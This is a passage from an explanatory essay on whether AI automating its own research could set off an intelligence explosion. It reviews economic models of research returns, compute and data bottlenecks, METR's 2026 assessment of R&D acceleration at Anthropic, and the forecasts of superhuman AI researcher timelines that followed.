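Every step is reasonable, but the size of each is largely a judgement. The doubling in step 2, for instance, lies between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7, which came from the source they trusted more, r would have been about 1.0 and the central case would not have accelerated.

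Estimates of the room for improvement are even more of a guess. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They add another four to ten powers of ten for ways to improve on human learning, such as better teaching material and algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints.

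They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of them, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year. In about 20 per cent, more than ten years of progress happened in that time. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including gains from more compute. Because they attribute half of that pace to software, three years of progress in one requires software alone to advance six times as fast as it has recently. By their rough calculation, only about a fifth of the simulated explosions were faster than the middle of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast.

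Much of the 60 per cent figure comes from the initial jump in speed, so it is weaker support for a self-sustaining loop than it may seem. At the median, software progress becomes eight times as fast on the first day. Even with no further acceleration, a year at that speed brings four years of overall progress. r starts at 1.2 and declines evenly to zero at the limit, so it drops below 1 only a sixth of the way there. The rarer outcome, ten years of progress in one, usually needs high returns that last. Its probability rose to about 32 per cent in a version where AI sped up research gradually before full automation, but that version also used more generous values for r and for the room left before the limit.

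### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues start from today's partly automated research. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. They measure each of these three links with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another, and multiply the three elasticities to get the strength of the loop.

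Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises ability by 2 per cent, each 1 per cent of ability adds 0.3 per cent to research effort, and each 1 per cent of effort eventually adds 1 per cent to efficiency. Multiplying these together, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.6 per cent. Each gain is smaller than the last, so the growth rate falls unless staff or chips are added. If the product were above 1, progress would speed up even with everything else held fixed.

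They could estimate two of the three elasticities. They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency had roughly tripled each year, as had research staff and compute for experiments. This return is similar to r, except that they count chips as well as people as research effort. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's capability. Multiplying effective training compute by 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

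Cunningham and colleagues had only a rough comparison for the last link. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since said that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, they would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and research needs more than labour.

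However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The current figure could be well above the average.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite puts efficiency gains at tenfold a year when every part of AI development is counted. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The inflated productivity figure makes it more likely that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but not by a comfortable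 margin.

### Whether returns would last

All these calculations treat r as either fixed or declining smoothly. It must fall eventually, because there is a limit to what software can do on given hardware. Forethought assumes a steady decline for simplicity, but Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could collapse early or stay high until software is close to its limit. Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner full automation comes, the fewer easy gains people will have used up, and the more likely r is to be above 1 at that point.

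Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts. If half the compute for training a model goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't, efficiency can at most double, because the second half of the compute is still needed. Progress would leap ahead and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. For instance, AI can easily check whether existing code runs faster, but coming up with new model designs may be much harder for it. The first sharp acceleration inside a company would therefore be weak evidence that the loop can keep going.

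The form of the equation is also an assumption. Jones's model raises A to a fixed power, and Ord shows that other equally simple choices give different results. If dA/dt equals A × log A, A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord also argues that these equations understate the importance of the generation time, which is how long one pass around the loop takes.

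### Human researchers as a guide to AI

Estimates of r come from periods when the number of people in a field grew steadily, but full automation could multiply research labour hundreds of times within months. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked these models mostly against growth of a few per cent a year.

Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort. If the count leaves out a neighbouring field that supplied many of the ideas, and that field grew faster, r comes out too high. Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from the staff and compute of AI companies. Compute had grown faster than staff, and they gave it about two-thirds of the weight in research. With the number of chips fixed, only labour could grow, which cut the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Their estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on whether they count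 compute as an input to past progress. Forethought also corrects for this, but by much less.

Copies of one AI may also work together differently from people. Eth and Davidson expect them to duplicate less work, because they can share everything they know. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, then gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' results come from a single run, so they show only that this could be a problem. One possible explanation is that copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas.

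### Efficiency and intelligence

In the equation, better algorithms produce more researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that an intelligence explosion remains to be modelled. Ord treats this result as something of a lower bound, because an AI could choose to make its successors smarter whenever that brought greater gains. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would speed up the loop more than a count of researchers suggests.

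The available data could instead overstate r. Most estimates of r for AI measure training efficiency, the compute needed to produce a model of given ability. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run the model. Davidson and Houlden think a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces that compute only two- to fourfold. Counting only gains in running efficiency, they cut the computer vision figure of 1.4 to about 1, then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as training small models to imitate large ones.

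Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot when a company trains with a lot of compute, but its gains are fairly small when the company trains with little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's ability only until they need more compute than the company has. Automated researchers could then keep producing better designs that the company has no way to use.

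They reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because the companies expected more chips every year, and so had little reason to look for others. An AI working with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit that stock. Academic researchers, who can't afford the largest training runs, already look for methods that suit their limited chips to some extent.

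## What could hold the software loop back

Most estimates of r describe what happens when research labour grows. AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, time for training runs and, for now, people to do the parts that AI can't. Any of these could become a bottleneck, limiting progress because the other inputs can't replace it.

Economists measure how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and a company then uses 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output however much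 of the other is available. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like pilots and aircraft.

### The tasks AI can't do

Even if AI does most of the research, people may still have to do the hardest parts, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

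Jones's growth equation leaves out this problem because it treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead divides research into tasks and lets AI improve in two ways. The paper defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work a given amount of compute yields on those tasks.

Suppose AI labour became unlimited but people still had to do some of the tasks. Research output could then rise to at most

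L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what the human staff would produce alone, α (alpha) is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, so the outer exponent is about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6 times what the staff would produce alone. If it can do nine-tenths of them, the ceiling is 10^2.56, or about 370 times.

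The sixfold ceiling is the product of two factors. The first is two, because staff no longer work on the automated half and can put twice as much time into the rest. The second is three, because plentiful automated work can partly make up for scarce human work, for instance when thousands of automated tests compensate for a less inspired choice of experiment. If σ were 0, the ceiling would be twofold.

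A company needs a great deal of AI labour to get near these ceilings. Suppose its AI systems supply 100 times as much labour as its staff. If AI can do half the tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives 5.5 times the staff's output, which is close to the ceiling. If AI can do nine-tenths, it gives only 68 times, far short of the ceiling of 370. Learning new tasks spreads the same chips over more work and adds no AI labour, while extra AI labour achieves little if the tasks left to people still limit output. An explosion therefore needs AI both to learn more tasks and to supply more labour.

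Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability each as a return to research. The efficiency return is r applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
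| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The efficiency return compares two growth rates. On Tadepalli's weighted average of four estimates, the work AI does per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at frontier companies have grown about 2.4-fold. He measured capability by the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on METR's measure, and he attributed 46 per cent of that growth to software. He then used the time skilled people took to do 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much research consists of long tasks. He estimated that each doubling of AI's task length automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do.

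AI progress exploded in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Almost half the uncertainty comes from the growth of efficiency, for which estimates in his sources range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. At his central figures, cutting the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would prevent the explosion.

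The capability return depends heavily on σ, which nobody has estimated for human and AI research tasks. Tadepalli took his value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, and his range runs from 0 to 0.83. With nine-tenths of tasks automated, that range puts the ceiling anywhere from 10 to about 760,000 times the staff's output. Setting σ to 0 would cut the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.35. Also using his lowest figure for how much each doubling of task length automates would cut it to about 0.5. The slower growth in task length that critics found inside OpenAI in mid-2026 would matter less. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability return would fall to 1 only if task length took about 450 days to double.

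His equations also assume that some tasks will always need people. If AI learned to do them all, there would be no ceiling and only efficiency would matter. Chan and colleagues cite a separate model, covering both software and hardware, in which sufficiently fast automation can set off an explosion even if some tasks still need people. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

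### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. AI researchers mostly learn what works by trying it, so once every experiment is as well designed as it can be, adding researchers might only lengthen the queue for chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

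speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is compute and L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. Here σ describes how well labour replaces compute. With compute fixed, the formula gives these speeds, as multiples of today's:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
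| 1 | 10 | 316 | No limit |

Epoch AI had raised the objection using a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At about that value, AI progress could never be more than about six times as fast as it is now, and would slow from there as ideas got harder to find.

Evidence from manufacturing may not apply well to AI companies, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 27 company-years of data from 2014 to 2024 to measure how much more research compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

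They then repeated the estimate on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so that what matters is how many such experiments a company can run. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that adding labour without more large experiments achieves almost nothing.

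Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending, as happens when compute and labour are substitutes. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, as happens when experiments and labour are complements.

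If σ is above 1, the software loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as research advances (β is negative), which they consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the estimate near 0 could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices in a different way. In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill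 suggested that σ might fall over time, in which case an explosion could begin and then fizzle out.

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. Estimates for other industries come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers more capable. In a small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is abundant. Davidson thinks AIs doing research could reorganise in days or weeks.

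He also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability, which helps only if those models remain informative. If test models have to keep up with the best ones, each gain in efficiency goes into making them more capable, and the number of large experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that large experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade, since training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near 0. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew quickly throughout that decade.

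So a lot depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales and that more research might improve the method, but they find the evidence mixed.

Davidson's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, scarce chips would slow an explosion only a little at first, but much more later. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 6 to 10 times as fast as today. With 100,000 times the labour, it would be 20 to 316 times as fast. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

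### Data

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate skills to AI systems that are better than they are.

AI already generates practice material for itself in mathematics and coding, which partly addresses the data bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the dispute over how far this can go. Davidson expects AI to become much better at learning from little data, since people show that it is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice Waymo's self-driving cars needed. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and he expects the market to solve the problem.

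Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, doubts that money can solve the problem quickly. Skills such as choosing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running very large computing clusters exist mainly in people's heads, and some depend on studies nobody has done yet. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, companies would first need months of recordings, and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

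Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for frontier companies. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, his company needs experts at attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. He warns that companies that hurry will "just produce slop".

Reed's chip factory example is barely relevant to the software loop, which needs no new chips. Frontier companies also employ many of the best AI researchers, and a computer can quickly test whether a change to their code makes training faster. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to keep an acceleration narrow than to prevent one. The main exception is research judgement, which may be the skill people are slowest to hand over. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was good, so AI would have few examples to learn from.

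Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most progress in algorithms has been progress in data, including better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering probably helps only once, so AI researchers might be unable to repeat some past gains. Practice environments look more promising, since AI could help design them.

### Training runs and time around the loop

Frontier training runs can take three months or more. An AI that designed a far better successor in an afternoon would still have to wait for the training run to finish.

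Companies have two ways to shorten the wait. They can keep improving an existing model after its main training run, as they already do, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten each run, as Eth and Davidson suggest. If training became four times as efficient, a company could halve the length of the run and still put twice as much effective compute into the new model. The next run could be shorter again. But a company can't use the same portion of an efficiency gain both to save time and to make the model more capable.

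Ord shows why this wait matters so much in theory. The usual equations have the form

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A is efficiency, as before, and k is a constant. In Jones's equation with full automation, p equals 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is. The equation then reaches infinity on a definite date. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, without crossing it.

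That result depends on AI improving continuously, with every gain feeding back at once. Real improvements come in steps, each lasting one generation time, because somebody has to finish a better system before it can help build the next. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second.

Suppose p is 2, A starts at 1, and A grows at a rate of A² per three months. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after three months. Now suppose each pass around the loop takes three months and adds A² to A. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after 15 months, about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of passes fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

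A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many passes in a finite time. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who wrote about the speed of AI progress in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of their speed halves the time needed for the next. If the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. But shorter passes aren't always enough. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit and speed would never become infinite.

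Ord doubts that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. Improving the method for the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines takes decades. If Solomonoff's passes could never be shorter than three months, the first doublings would take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later doubling would also take three months, which is steady growth of 16-fold a year.

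Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar path. Progress would speed up while AI shortened each pass through the loop, continue at a fast but steady rate once passes could get no shorter, and level off as possible improvements ran out. A minimum time per pass would not make the explosion safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and did nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

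### Telling the limits apart

If progress slowed, the cause could be any of these limits, or it could be that ideas were getting harder to find. More specific data would help tell them apart.

| Limit | What the data would show if it were binding |
|---|---|
| Human judgement | AI does a growing share of tasks, but research output barely rises, and staff spend their time on a few remaining kinds of work |
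| Chips for experiments | Promising ideas wait for chips, extra researchers add little, and companies spend a growing share of their research money on experiments |
| Data | Ability rises quickly where a computer can check the answers and slowly elsewhere, while spending on human experts climbs |
| Training time | The time between model generations stops falling, even though training keeps getting more efficient |

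Outsiders have little of this information. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the amount of compute that companies use to run AI for their own research. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a simple test for the chip bottleneck: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Suppose doubling both would bring 80 per cent more progress. If doubling compute alone would bring 70 per cent more and doubling researchers alone only 5 per cent, chips are the bottleneck. If doubling either alone would bring about 34 per cent more, σ is close to 1.

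The answers would describe a doubling, though, and an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by far more. A better test would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones. A company could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents but no more chips for experiments.

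## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies publish two kinds of figure on how much AI helps their own research. Labour uplift is how much more productive a worker is with AI, and the research speed-up is how much faster AI makes overall AI progress. The strength of the software loop depends on the research speed-up, but it is much easier to ask people about their own productivity, so most published figures are for labour uplift, which is usually much larger than the research speed-up.

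### From faster workers to faster progress

Suppose a researcher's project takes ten days, half of them spent writing code and half on choosing the experiment, waiting for it to run and reading the results. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 6.25 days, so the researcher is only 1.6 times as productive.

The gain shrinks again at the level of the company, whose overall progress speeds up less than its researchers do. Progress also depends on chips for experiments, and part of it comes from training on more compute each year, which faster staff don't speed up. Forethought assumes that labour and experiments count equally towards better software, and that software accounts for half of all progress. Under these assumptions, doubling every worker's productivity makes software improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. The other half of progress continues at its old pace,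 so overall progress is only roughly 1.2 times as fast.

| Labour uplift | Software progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

By this estimate, AI would have to make a company's staff nine times as productive to double its pace of progress. If researchers can't easily make up for scarce chips, the same productivity gain speeds up progress less. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, near the estimate for American manufacturing, making staff twelve times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

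### What workers report

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In a METR trial from the first half of 2025, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. AI tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026, but the developers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

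METR then started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February 2026 update, it reported that the spread of AI had made productivity on individual tasks harder to measure. Presumably, developers who depend on AI avoid submitting tasks they might have to do by hand, so the trial misses the work on which AI helps most.

Much of the evidence therefore comes from surveys. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful the resulting work is). An engineer who uses AI to build ten charts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make would have a high speed figure, because making them by hand would have taken much longer, but a low value figure, because the charts are of little use.

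Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined what the figure implies for research. He found that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, the uplift from coding agents alone is more than a factor of two in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be wordier.

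In the spring of 2026, outsiders gave much lower figures than Anthropic's staff did. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. Anthropic's staff soon reported fourfold gains. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that if the gain were literally fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if its staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls this very unlikely.

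METR had doubts about these surveys too. Its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put their uplift at about 12 times, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated it as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

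### METR inside Anthropic

Checking whether models are improving faster is a better approach than relying on workers' impressions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt to do this so far.

Anthropic had set a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research progress. In its public August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain assessment, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

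In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

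METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the public version at length, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also gave METR about 15 interviews, but turned down a few requests.

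METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the last year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

The estimates depend heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR got a higher figure by adding newer internal models, the last of which finished training in September or October.

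Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. It makes sense that their range is wider than the index's interval, which covers only the scatter in the scores, because METR also doubted whether the scores measure the right thing.

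METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess was that AI now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon.

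That is partly an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on METR's list of alternatives, which outsiders can't inspect. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

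That reason is plausible, and METR has no obvious motive to exaggerate. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Its researchers had also thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Still, researchers within METR disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, as did researchers within Anthropic.

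METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index consists of tasks that a computer or a marking scheme can check. AI improves fastest on such tasks, so the index may exaggerate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has at times understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

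METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, chips for experiments or data over the next 12 months. If that is right, the limits that could hold back the software loop are not yet close. But METR said it was not confident, and it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the project.

### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project responded within a week, first separating AI's contribution from other causes. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI's research speed-up is 1.8 when the causes add and 2^0.8, or 1.74, when they multiply. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7.

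Few people had expected that much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But METR's estimate is uncertain enough to remove most of the surprise. The second method puts the speed-up from AI at about 1.2, within Greenblatt's range, if Anthropic's pace has risen to only 1.3 times its earlier level, and at about 2.4 if the pace has tripled.

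Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a company will have a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of their own productivity, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
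| Uplift per index point | The rising gain in research speed from each extra point of ability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | A software loop that feeds itself | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The dates for uplift per index point are December if staff have reported their uplift accurately, and July if AI automated nothing important a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since. Davidson's model estimates that superintelligence would take around a year if the software loop can explode, but whether it can is disputed.

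The February date comes from the group's full model, which simulates many possible histories under different assumptions. The group kept only the histories in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 was about 1.7. In a typical one of these, AI already chose experiments as well as a median company researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those histories.

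All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which can do virtually all office work, will arrive before 2028.

The methods are not fully independent, because most use evidence from Anthropic. The filtered model starts from METR's estimate for Anthropic, the automation and labour figures come from Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic's models account for much of the recent rise in ability. An error in how Anthropic measures itself would therefore move most of the dates together. The group also admitted that it had not worked out why its earlier model failed. When fewer than one simulation in 25 comes close to the observed value, those that do may share unusual assumptions that happen to produce the right number for November.

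### A year of shortening forecasts

The November forecast was the group's third of 2026, and each had brought the dates forward. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 months, rather than every 5.5. He also now required an automated coder to handle tasks that take people one year, rather than three. At one doubling every four months, the second change alone moves the date forward by about six months.

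However, nobody knows what task length would be enough, and in August the group added a method that doesn't require knowing it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how quickly coding uplift minus one doubles. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. If uplift goes from 1.5 to 2, 3 and then 5, the excess has doubled three times. They extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder. The group's forecast dates barely changed in August. At the time, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

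Several forecast revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly to evidence, because careful forecasters should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Mowshowitz thinks roughly this about everyone who changed their mind in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks what people had expected METR to find, given what the companies had already said. He also thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

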